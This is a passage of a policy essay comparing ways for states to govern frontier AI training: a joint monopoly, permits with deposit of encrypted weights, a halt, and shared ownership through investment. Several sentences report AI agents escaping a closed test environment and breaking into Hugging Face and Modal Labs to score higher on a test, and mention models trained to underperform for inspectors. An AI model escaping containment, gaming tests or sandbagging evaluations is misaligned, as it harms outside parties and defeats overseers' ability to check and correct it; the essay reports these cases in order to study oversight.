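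The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal, addresses the problem of lawful clusters more directly. It would set up an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources and move most frontier computing, for both training and running models, into a small number of monitored sites, starting with the existing large data centres. AI research above a compute threshold would be lawful only at these sites, and the threshold would fall as algorithms improved. A large private cluster would then be a violation in itself, much like the unauthorised uranium mine.

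The drawback is that one organisation would decide who can use advanced AI at all. The strategy therefore gives member states several ways to stop it. A minority of them, perhaps 30%, could switch off the chips remotely. The sites would also be far from cities, so that as a last resort a state could attack them without killing many people. This combines a monopoly with the threat of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose between rivals, and it means accepting that a monopoly can't guarantee its own good behaviour. It also creates a new risk that, once companies and hospitals relied on those sites, a minority of governments could interrupt their work during an unrelated quarrel.

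### A monopoly that grows without a ban

Belfield proposes reaching a similar arrangement more gradually. The United States and its allies would agree on a pilot project with AI companies, run it, and raise their investment according to the results. They would then bring in the remaining projects, and seek agreements with adversaries last. Founding the project would not require a ban on competitors. Much of the restriction would come from a companion agreement under which states without certified AI regulation could not import the most advanced chips.

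Cost would also give most companies good reason to join the joint developer. Belfield estimated that a training run in 2030 could reach 2 × 10^29 FLOP, which would require tens of millions of chips, about five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars. Few companies could pay for that alone.

A pilot lets governments find out whether they can run a joint project before anyone gives up a working one. If it goes badly, they lose some money. A legal monopoly allows no such trial, because the joint developer is the only developer from the first day, and its failure would leave no other. But the gradual route gives the holders of a shared model no guarantee until the last outside project has joined. Belfield expects that building these institutions may take years or decades, while new records for AI capability have lately come every 53 days on average.

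The case also assumes that progress will keep depending mainly on scale. Belfield acknowledges that it would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly. At the sixfold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimate, a model that took 2 × 10^29 FLOP to train in 2030 would take about 5.6 × 10^27 in 2032, less than 3% as much. High costs might keep outsiders from reaching the frontier, but would not stop them from matching an older joint model. A legal ban could cover those smaller training runs if they could be detected.

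MacAskill's own scheme leaves an opening for other developers, so the contrast with a legal monopoly is less sharp than it looks. Instead of the outright ban, his draft treaty has the approval rule for runs above 10^27 FLOP, and the project must also be able to verify that the new model is not gaining the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. This condition resembles the licences of 1946, under which nations could run reactors that were no use for bombs. It would be harder to apply, because there is no known equivalent of denatured fuel. A model good enough at programming to be worth a 10^27 FLOP run will probably be of some help in AI research too.

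Members need no approval for training runs below the limit. If the limit stayed at 10^27 FLOP for two years, a run of that size would by then produce a model as capable as one that takes 3.6 × 10^28 FLOP to train today, and a member could lawfully surpass the joint model if nobody had updated it. The project may change the limit and would presumably lower it. But a lower limit would bring more applications from its own members, and if the project granted many of them, it would become one of several developers while also licensing its competitors.

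## The case for several developers under joint permission

The holders of a shared model could use a joint developer to make sure that nobody overtakes it alone, but a veto over successors would also do this. Under a pure permit system, companies and states would go on developing AI, and a joint body that trains nothing itself would have to approve any training run above a limit. Any model that turned out better than the shared one would also enter shared custody. MacAskill's draft treaty already contains an approval rule for runs above 10^27 FLOP, but there it protects a project that trains the best models itself.

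### One run from application to deposit

In a hypothetical case, nine states hold a model that scores 174 on the ECI, and six of them must agree to decrypt it. A company in one of these states wants to train a better model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP, three times the limit. It has a million chips that each complete 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so training would take about 87 days.

The company first applies to the joint body. It declares where the chips are, how many operations it will use, which weights it will start from, what post-training it plans and how it will guard the checkpoints. It also predicts the finished model's ability from smaller runs.

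The hardest part of the application is arguing that the training will be safe. The nearest thing to a template is OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026. OpenAI wants developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents in which a model acted against its developers' intentions. Ideally the documents would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to foresee. The joint body would therefore be judging weaker arguments than aviation regulators are used to.

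Suppose the review takes 60 days and the joint body approves the run on the condition that the company stops for a week after pretraining and another week after reinforcement learning, so that inspectors can test the model. At the first stop, the inspectors briefly fine-tune a copy so that it follows instructions well enough for them to test what it can do. The permit covers only this run, so the company needs a new one to train the same weights further next year.

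At the second stop the model scores 180. If it had scored 170, the company could have kept it and sold it freely. Because it has passed 174, the company must encrypt the weights and hand each of the nine states its part. To check that they have received the real model, the states decrypt it inside a secure facility with the consent of six of them, put new test questions to it and compare the answers with those from the company's copy. After that the company deletes its own copies, including the checkpoints. Inspectors can check the storage they know about, but nobody can prove that no other copy exists.

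The handover takes another 30 days, so the whole process lasts a little over six months. The company then sells access to the model from the secure facility and keeps much of the revenue. Without a reward like this, it would have little reason to pay for the run.

Depositing a model creates shared custody only if the developer gives up its own copies. If the developer kept a working copy and gave the states a second one, it could still run, change or release the model without anyone's consent. That bargain would be easier to reach, and states with no AI developer might accept it because it would give them access to the best model.

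### The nearest proposals

OpenAI's leaders proposed something like the permit half of this system in November 2026. On November 22 the company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for using perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a common measure that developers could use to set shared safety standards. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, developers would promise not to pass common limits until they understood what their models were doing and had better tools to monitor them. They would also agree on common tests and check each other's safety claims.

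Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed a series of limits in place of this single stopping point. They want AI companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They would base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do.

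Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where that first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it or what would happen to a company that did not. Pachocki does not give a first limit either, though his mutual checks partly address the problem of inspection. These gaps are large, since the limits might bind next month or in three years, and a company that broke its promise would gain a lead and suffer only some embarrassment. Agreement on the details may also be slow. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman has taken OpenAI's staff through three pacing proposals that the industry has discussed, and expects the company to find it hard to get every frontier developer to agree.

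Both proposals are for an agreement among companies. No state would receive a veto or any part of the weights, and a company that properly passed a limit would own the resulting model outright. OpenAI does want governments involved in other ways. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September, proposes linked national and international standards, common measurements and incident reports, with the United States in the lead. Such standards might supply the missing checker, but they would not change who holds the weights.

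Companies may need governments even for a limited agreement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes that companies in democratic countries first agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he warns that some forms of coordination among companies are legally difficult and will need government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. A limit set by states would largely avoid this problem.

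Many people who build these models want governments to prepare for such limits. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They want the option of buying time but do not ask anyone to slow down yet. Their reason is that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a situation in which everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but whoever slows down alone risks defeat. OpenAI says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed training environment, and that the pause had "a real competitive cost", as Constantin reported. A permit rule would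 reduce that disadvantage by holding back every developer it covers at once.

The signatories include Amodei, Pachocki and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The statement is therefore good evidence that company leaders would welcome a common rule, but weaker evidence of what employees think independently of their employers. The signatories do not propose a limit, a permit body or the deposit of weights. One of them, Ilya Sutskever, head of the AI company Safe Superintelligence, says the effort will work only if it is international and could make things worse if done badly.

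### What rivalry preserves

If only one company develops frontier models, a flaw in its training method may affect all of them. Several developers will use somewhat different methods, so one company's model may reveal a fault in another's. Inspectors also learn more from five laboratories than from one, because they can see which safeguards work elsewhere and ask why a particular applicant lacks them.

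This protection is limited because the leading companies train their models in broadly similar ways. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a test. Amodei writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

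Rivalry can also spread good practice. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. He says that after a few have done so, other companies become much more interested in the practice, though this is his account of his own company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the effect exists but objects that Anthropic is also racing toward superintelligence, which pushes its rivals to do the same.

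A permit system could separate the two races to some extent. Nobody could lawfully pass the limit without convincing the joint body, so the developer with the best evidence of safety would be the first to move on. Safety research would then bring a commercial reward that it now mostly lacks. This is perhaps the best argument for permits. A monopoly would create no equivalent incentive, because a sole developer has no competitor to beat to the next approval. The argument assumes that the joint body can tell good evidence from bad.

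With several developers, there would also be no single institution with everything needed to train and authorize a successor. The joint body would have a veto and a store of encrypted models, but no researchers or chips to train a successor. A laboratory would have the researchers and chips, but could not lawfully use them above the limit without joint permission. A government that seized a laboratory would still need to break the agreement openly to train above the limit, and officials who took over the joint body would not gain the ability to train anything. Altman and Brockman make a related point in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, writing that commercial competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". OpenAI elsewhere describes the safer future as one in which power is broadly distributed. The company has an obvious interest in this argument, since a monopoly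 might put it out of business. After several rounds of deposit, however, the joint store would contain every model that had passed the limit, so control of the weights would be more concentrated than skills and chips.

Joint permission would hardly affect most developers. When OpenAI's leaders first called for oversight of superintelligence in 2023, they warned against applying similar standards to technology "far below this bar" (quoted in The Decoder). A hospital that trains a small model to read scans would not need a permit. A monopoly could also exempt the hospital, but it would have to close or absorb every frontier company.

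For the same reason, a rival state might find permits easier to accept. Stalin would have had to give up a national bomb programme under the Baruch Plan, whereas China could keep its AI companies under a permit system. The drawback is a return to the mix of national programmes and inspectors that the American consultants rejected in 1946.

### Dashing past the limit

A developer that stops just below the limit has chips, staff and a nearly finished model, so it could break the agreement and soon have a better model. The million chips in the example would need 58 days to go from 10^27 to 3 × 10^27 FLOP, and ten million would need six days. By comparison, the consultants of 1946 hoped for two or three years' warning if a state diverted fuel from a power station.

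A short dash would not necessarily bring a large lead. Tripling the computation, worth a little under four months on the central estimate of Ho and colleagues, adds only about 4 ECI points. This assumes that training an existing model further works as well as a new run with three times the computation, and it leaves out gains from better algorithms. But 4 points could be enough to start a much longer lead if they let the developer automate much of its research.

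The joint body can respond by setting the limit well below the level it fears and by inspecting large clusters every week or two. This gives it some time, but the lower limit also means that more harmless runs need permits. A monopoly has an advantage here, because outsiders would have less experience and smaller clusters, and would start from further behind.

Another reply is to keep several rivals close together. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, describes a threat of sabotage that might lead rivals to settle for advancing at a similar pace. If several developers with comparable clusters were waiting at the same limit and one made a dash past it, the others could catch up within about two months, and their governments could disrupt the dash sooner. Permits would make the threat of sabotage less dangerous, because a state that knew the size, location and purpose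 of a rival's approved training run would be less likely to mistake it for a dash and attack.

The limit on capability could then rise in steps. Raising it by 7 ECI points every six months would allow progress to continue at its present average pace, but the leading developers would bunch together at each step, and the frontrunner would lose its lead. If American developers waited at an ECI score of 174, Chinese developers would catch up in about seven months. The US government wants American laboratories to stay ahead, so it would probably see this as helping China.

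A balance between rivals also does little to protect states that have no frontier developer. New Zealand, for example, could not match a rival's dash ahead or credibly threaten to sabotage it, so its protection would still have to come from its share of the deposited models.

### When deposit comes too late

In the example, the company keeps a pretrained model in its own data centre for 71 days before the states take custody. During that time, someone could steal the weights, the company could use the model to speed up its research, or the model could cause harm by itself.

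Recent models have been dangerous at this stage. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, as Axios reported. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber ability. A deposit at the end of training would have come too late to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, and the other two models would have acquired these abilities under their developers' sole control.

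The joint body could apply its controls earlier by demanding secure test environments before it issued a permit, requiring a deposit at each stop, and forbidding the company to use the model for research until the states had custody. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted two milder measures. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and it has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of its weights and its work on alignment (making models act as intended). A permit could make such delays compulsory and extend the 14 days until the deposit was complete.

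A ban on using the model for research would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because developers have to run a model to test it. Early deposits also leave a gap, because they give the states a copy of the weights while the company keeps its own to continue training. Closing that gap would require joint control of the training itself.

### Reliance on what developers disclose

The permit body would judge each run largely on information from the applicant, who knows more about the run and may have billions of dollars at stake. A developer could understate the size of a run, leave out a failed test, or train the model to do poorly on the inspectors' questions.

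Amodei's answer is to have outside evaluators work inside the companies. They would come from independent organisations such as METR, which tests AI models, and have continuing access much like that of employees. They would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and study the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compares them to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Anthropic has begun to work with such evaluators.

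This would help a great deal with honest mistakes and make deception harder. It would not be enough by itself, because a company that admits an evaluator voluntarily can also send the evaluator away. Access also doesn't guarantee that problems get fixed. Government supervisors identified serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank well before it failed in 2023 but did not get the bank to fix them in time. For a permit system, the member states would have to appoint and pay the evaluators, and the evaluators would need a legal right to report directly to the joint body.

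Current American policy gives companies much more freedom than that. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that six AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight on September 29, 2026. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed to slow it.

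Competitors could do some of the checking, as Pachocki suggests. They have the skill and the motive to find faults in a rival's application. But they might exaggerate a fault to delay the rival, or overlook one if they all wanted a higher limit. They would also learn each other's secrets. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's perplexity scores shows competitors more clearly where the company stands, and a full application would reveal far more. The joint body would therefore need its own expert staff, many of whom it would have to hire from the companies it regulates. Even these experts could inspect only the sites they knew about, so a developer with a hidden cluster could avoid inspection by not applying.

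## The case for training no successor until set conditions are met

Under a permit system, inspectors must decide which large training runs are safe enough to approve. If the holders of a shared model got every AI power to stop frontier training for a time, any frontier training run would be a violation, and nobody would have to judge a safety case. The shared model would also stay current, since a model that scored 174 on the ECI when training stopped would still be among the best in the world years later.

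A halt would freeze the gaps between models as well as their levels, so open-weight models would stay about 8 points behind. But it would not give the states custody of any model. If they held only one of the two top models, the company behind the other would keep it throughout the halt.

### A halt led by the United States and China

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe before building it, and that solving this problem could take decades.

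The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council, which needs consensus to act. A technical body would do the daily work. Its director could tighten a limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. The draft sets these limits:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
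| Post-training, including any further training of a model made before the agreement, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Any run between 10^22 FLOP and the limit that applies to it | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and may use only listed methods |
| Any run below 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |

The highest limit is a thousandth of the 10^27 FLOP in MacAskill's draft treaty, and the cluster of 100,000 chips described earlier would reach it in about seven hours. This limit is slightly below what some near-frontier models of 2025 required, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues set it so low because nobody can predict how large a run has to be to produce a dangerous model. The technical body could make exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

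For the holders of a shared model, the limit on post-training matters most. Six of the nine states could still decrypt and fine-tune their model, but could not use more than 10^23 FLOP to improve it.

Runs this small need few chips, so governments would have 120 days to bring every cluster larger than 16 H100s (a common Nvidia AI chip) into declared sites, where inspectors would check what the chips were computing. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. The coalition could also demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours. But the Executive Council would have to approve the inspection by consensus, so China or the United States could block one on its own territory. Each would then have to rely on its own intelligence services, which are expected under the draft to run separate checks anyway. As a last resort, members could sabotage or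 bomb a project that was trying to build superintelligence.

The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or cheaper to train, let developers spread a training run over scattered sites, or make AI chips more efficient. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. To check compliance, officials would interview people who used to do the restricted research, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. They admit that a few people trying a new approach on ordinary computers might escape notice.

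Some of the researchers might be AI systems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that improving algorithms is mostly intellectual work, which AI may take over relatively early. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much, so their draft focuses on training and puts few limits on running existing models. That judgement looks dated now that Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. A halt that began today would probably have to control how people use the best existing models, and shared custody is one way to do that.

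### Twenty years or no end date

In the first phase of *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, countries would immediately pass national laws meant to keep anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years, including a ban on AI that improves other AI and strict licences for large models. They would then build international institutions to stop rivalry from undoing these laws. In the last phase, scientists would work out how to build very powerful AI that people can control.

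The 20 years are a target for how long the measures should hold. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted has no end date, though they suggest conditions for lifting it: a years-long record of success in alignment research, a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored project to continue development.

A country that starts with national laws can act before any treaty exists, but it loses ground to its rivals until they pass similar laws. *A Narrow Path* also relies on regulators having some independence from political leaders, which would be hard to guarantee in China.

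Either plan would require custody to last a very long time. A stolen model normally loses value as better ones appear, but during a halt the held model would be about as tempting to thieves after twenty years as it was at the start.

### The first successor after a halt

A halt postpones the choice between one joint developer and several. Once governments lift the limit, whoever has the most chips ready will probably train the first model above 174, unless a rule decides otherwise. That model could be far better than the held one. If the world's computing capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI's November figures suggest, it would be about 119 times larger after five years. By the formula of Ho and colleagues, a run 119 times larger than the biggest one before the halt would add roughly 19 ECI points even with unchanged algorithms. The held model, current until then, would be well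 over a year out of date after that single run.

The real jump might be smaller, because companies would have less reason to buy chips they could not use for frontier training. Scher and colleagues would also let the Executive Council limit chip production. Finke would raise the limit on training gradually.

This leaves open who owns the first successor. Scher and colleagues come closest to answering this by making a global project one of their conditions. Finke assumes that everyone outside such a project would stay under the old limit, which would make the project the sole joint developer. The holders could instead reopen training under permits and require the deposit of any model above 174. Agreeing on this would be easier before the halt than at its end, when each state will have a better idea of whether it would win a race.

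### Conditions for lifting the limit

Finke looked for guidance in earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, the climate and the ozone layer. None of them sets specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. Most of their exit rules concern a state that wants to leave before the goal has been reached. The Biological Weapons Convention requires three months' notice, while the treaty banning nuclear weapons requires twelve months and doesn't let a state at war leave until the war is over. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, any one state could end the treaty for everyone by giving two years' notice, as Japan did.

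Finke proposes four tests for a relaxation condition:

- **Accuracy:** the condition should be met only when the risks really have fallen, even if companies spend heavily on satisfying its wording.
- **Verifiability:** all members should be able to tell whether it has been met.
- **Sovereignty:** a government that changes its mind about AI should have a plausible way out.
- **Precedent:** similar conditions should have worked in earlier treaties.

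Finke tentatively ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, and grades seven options:

| Option | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No relaxation condition | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single worldwide AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
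| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

Only progress in preparedness, which covers safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, gets a high grade for accuracy, but it is difficult to define. A council of experts could decide when the world was ready, but governments might not accept how it weighed extinction against unemployment. A narrower test might be whether paid testers can get a model to produce harmful output. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent about 3,000 hours on one system and none broke through on all ten test cases. When its developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

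Counting incidents is simpler, and one database lists 370 for 2025. But a low count over a few years with limited models would be weak evidence about more powerful ones, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause incidents on purpose.

Recent political proposals face the same trade-off. In September 2026 Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed to pause advanced AI development in the United States until a new federal agency was running and had set rules and a process for reviewing models. It would be easy to see when these conditions had been met, but a working agency is not evidence that the next model would be safe. The bill would also ban superintelligence permanently. It is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. A public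 statement from late 2025, quoted in the conference version of Scher and colleagues' proposal, calls for "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and for strong public support. These conditions are closer to what matters, but governments could argue for years about whether they had been met.

Since nobody can yet write good conditions, Finke recommends leaving them for later. States would limit training computation for five years and set up an organisation to propose conditions, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society. If the member states could not then agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Finke's precedent is the Vienna Convention of 1985, which committed states to research on the ozone layer and led two years later to the binding limits of the Montreal Protocol. AI develops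 much faster than the ozone layer thins, so Finke would impose limits at the start and defer only the conditions.

### Better algorithms under a fixed limit

A limit on computation would not keep a held model current if algorithms kept improving. Suppose the model took 10^26 FLOP to train and the limit for everyone is 10^24. Other developers could lawfully match the model once algorithms had become a hundred times more efficient. That would take a little over four years at the threefold annual gain that Scher and colleagues use, and about two and a half years at the sixfold gain that Ho and colleagues estimate. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates of up to 60-fold, at which it would take about 13 months. Finke's agreement limits only computation, so other developers could well match the held model before the five years were over.

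The coalition could keep lowering the limit, but it would then have to monitor ever smaller clusters. If efficiency tripled every year, one chip could do the work of sixteen current chips after two and a half years. *The Closing Window* warns that control through computing power would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

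This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research too. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) partly supports them. It finds that only very tight caps on computation would slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and suggests combining caps with legal measures. There is some precedent for restricting research. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is created. But much of the relevant knowledge about AI is already public or spread across private companies.

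Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given capability to about a seventh, which Scher and colleagues equate with two years of ordinary progress. A similar discovery made in secret could upset the agreement with little warning. A halt with research restrictions would probably slow the held model's decline a great deal, but it might not stop the decline entirely.

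### The benefits forgone

A halt would also delay any good a better model could do. Scher and colleagues reply that people could keep using existing models and developers could still build specialised ones. MIRI's *Summary* of an earlier report gives the example of narrow AI that helps solve medical problems. This reply answers only part of the objection, because a more capable general model might lead to treatments that narrow tools would miss, and some patients would die before those treatments became available.

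Whether that sacrifice is worthwhile depends mostly on how large the danger is. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. Someone who thinks the risk is one in ten thousand could reasonably prefer to go ahead.

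Some people who take the danger seriously would prefer a shorter pause, in which AI systems would do much of the safety research. Scher and colleagues doubt this would work, because the first systems able to help might not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones might not be trustworthy.

Others would slow development without stopping it. A plan by six authors, including the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, would spread superintelligence development over perhaps a decade, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues especially for "building the brakes", so that governments can stop if they get stronger evidence that they need to. Building the brakes would require giving up much less than halting now, but a held model would keep falling behind until somebody used them.

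### States outside the agreement

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. A halt among the nine states in MacAskill's sketch, without China, would do little for their shared model, because a Chinese developer could reach 174 about as soon as before. The members would also have given up the right to train a successor.

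Scher and colleagues propose that members deny outsiders AI chips and the machines that make them, and enforce the rules with sanctions and, ultimately, force. A member could leave after twelve months' notice, but would first have to hand over or disable all its large chip clusters. This condition makes withdrawal much less dangerous to the other members, but it may also make governments less willing to join.

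Finke would instead let members leave quickly enough to stay ahead of an outsider. In Finke's scenario, a state that has been far behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest a frontier data centre has been built so far is about four months, so Finke recommends four months' notice. That is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile in a sample of 86 international agreements. If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

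The four-month notice period makes sense only if the limit is too high to reach without a frontier data centre. Under the 10^24 limit of Scher and colleagues, about 240 chips of the kind used in the earlier examples could complete a run in four months, and an outsider might already own that many. Members could not then leave before the outsider finished. A low limit must be paired with control of chips everywhere, because no reasonable notice period would give enough warning.

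### A ban that never ends or ends too soon

A halt without an end date could outlast the danger. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would both have to agree before anyone could relax the limits permanently, so either could keep them in place indefinitely. A country content with its position might do so even after safety research had succeeded. The draft requires a review conference every three years, but the conference could not overrule the Council.

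A fixed period has the opposite weakness. Developers who expected the limit to expire could spend the last years collecting chips and preparing for larger runs, as Finke acknowledges. A government that wanted to resume training could do so without breaking Finke's agreement, by rejecting every proposed condition for five years and then refusing the extension. Even an extension might not hold. The United States and Russia extended New START, their last treaty limiting nuclear arsenals, by five years just before it was due to expire in 2021, but Russia suspended its participation before the new term was over.

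As a partial remedy, Finke suggests letting a chosen subset of the members approve the conditions if unanimity seems too unlikely. The holders of a shared model could use the same six-of-nine rule that governs decryption. They could also keep the old limit in force until six states approved a replacement, so that no single government could end the halt by refusing to agree.

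## The case for leaving development outside joint control

A monopoly, a permit system and a halt would each require the leading AI powers to accept a joint body's authority over training. As of December 2026, neither the United States nor China shows any sign of doing so. Some writers therefore think other states should seek a stake in whatever gets trained rather than a say in who trains it. These states could buy shares in the companies or access to their models, or run one laboratory that competes with the rest.

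### Shares in the developer

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that one or more companies develop AGI, that people and governments anywhere be able to buy their shares, and that the host government regulate these companies and promise not to seize them. He thinks the present situation is already a rough version of this. The paper is partly an argument against moving further away from it, for example by nationalising AI companies.

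Its main example is a single American company. Foreign governments, including rivals such as China, could buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Each share would carry one, ten or a thousand votes. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares, but the rest might be open only to citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI. The company would also spread its data centres across several countries, so that the United States could not easily seize them all.

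For a state worried about successors, owning shares in an AI company has an advantage over custody of a model. The nine states in MacAskill's sketch would hold one encrypted file, whereas a shareholder owns part of the company that will make the next model. Suppose Canada bought 1% of a company whose best model scored 174 on the ECI. If the company trained a model that scored 188 a year later, Canada would still own 1% of the company and its profits, without a new treaty. Canada might have to keep buying shares to maintain that stake, since it would fall to 0.8% if the company issued a quarter more shares and Canada bought none of them.

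However, a share is tied to one company, and another company may build the best model. Bostrom suggests that investors buy into all the plausible contenders, which works only if they all sell shares. More importantly, a shareholder keeps a claim on profits and a vote when the company builds a successor, but has no right to the weights or even to use the model.

Shareholders' votes may not count for much either. Anthropic filed on October 26, 2026 to list its shares on the Nasdaq. Public investors get one vote per share, but Dario Amodei and six others will together hold 50.1% of the votes (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*), so outside shareholders could all vote the same way on an ordinary matter and still lose. A separate trust elects most of the board (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). These arrangements may protect long-term research from impatient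 investors.

Wei Dai, who turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first funding round, objects that the model would reward founders and early investors for increasing the risk of catastrophe. Bostrom replies that governments could tax very large gains more heavily and that it would be wrong to confiscate the property of people who invested under the existing rules.

### How it compares with a government project

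Bostrom compares open investment with three historical models: the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs; CERN, the European physics laboratory that its member states run together; and Intelsat, the satellite organisation that MacAskill also uses as a model.

| Model for AGI | Who would own it | Who would pay | Main drawbacks in Bostrom's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open global investment | Investors around the world, including governments | Mostly private investors | People in poor countries would have very little influence, and the host country would collect most of the tax |
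| Manhattan Project | The US government | American taxpayers | It would exclude 95.8% of the world's population and could concentrate power |
| CERN | Member states jointly | Member governments | Secrets would be hard to keep with staff from many countries, and the project might be slow |
| Intelsat | Member states, roughly in proportion to what they invest | Member governments | It would need a treaty, which takes time, and would leave out private investors |

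Bostrom grants that a CERN for AGI could be fairer than an American project and more acceptable to the great powers. An Intelsat for AGI might seem more legitimate than a company, and its members could shield their profits from American tax. None of the four models would by itself prevent competing projects.

Bostrom compares ownership using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everybody owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything. The coefficient for world share ownership is roughly 0.90 to 0.92. For an American government project it would be about 0.96, even if every American had an equal stake, so open investment is slightly less unequal on this measure. But the calculation treats votes as if they were spread like shares, and at Anthropic seven people have most of the votes.

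The legal argument is stronger. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in 1943 and 1944 that their countries would keep cooperating fully on atomic energy after the war unless both agreed to stop. Congress unilaterally ended the cooperation with the McMahon Act of 1946, and Britain had to build its own bomb. Bostrom points out that even a ratified treaty gives foreign states no remedy in American courts once Congress passes a conflicting law. Private property is better protected because the US Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for what it takes, including from foreigners.

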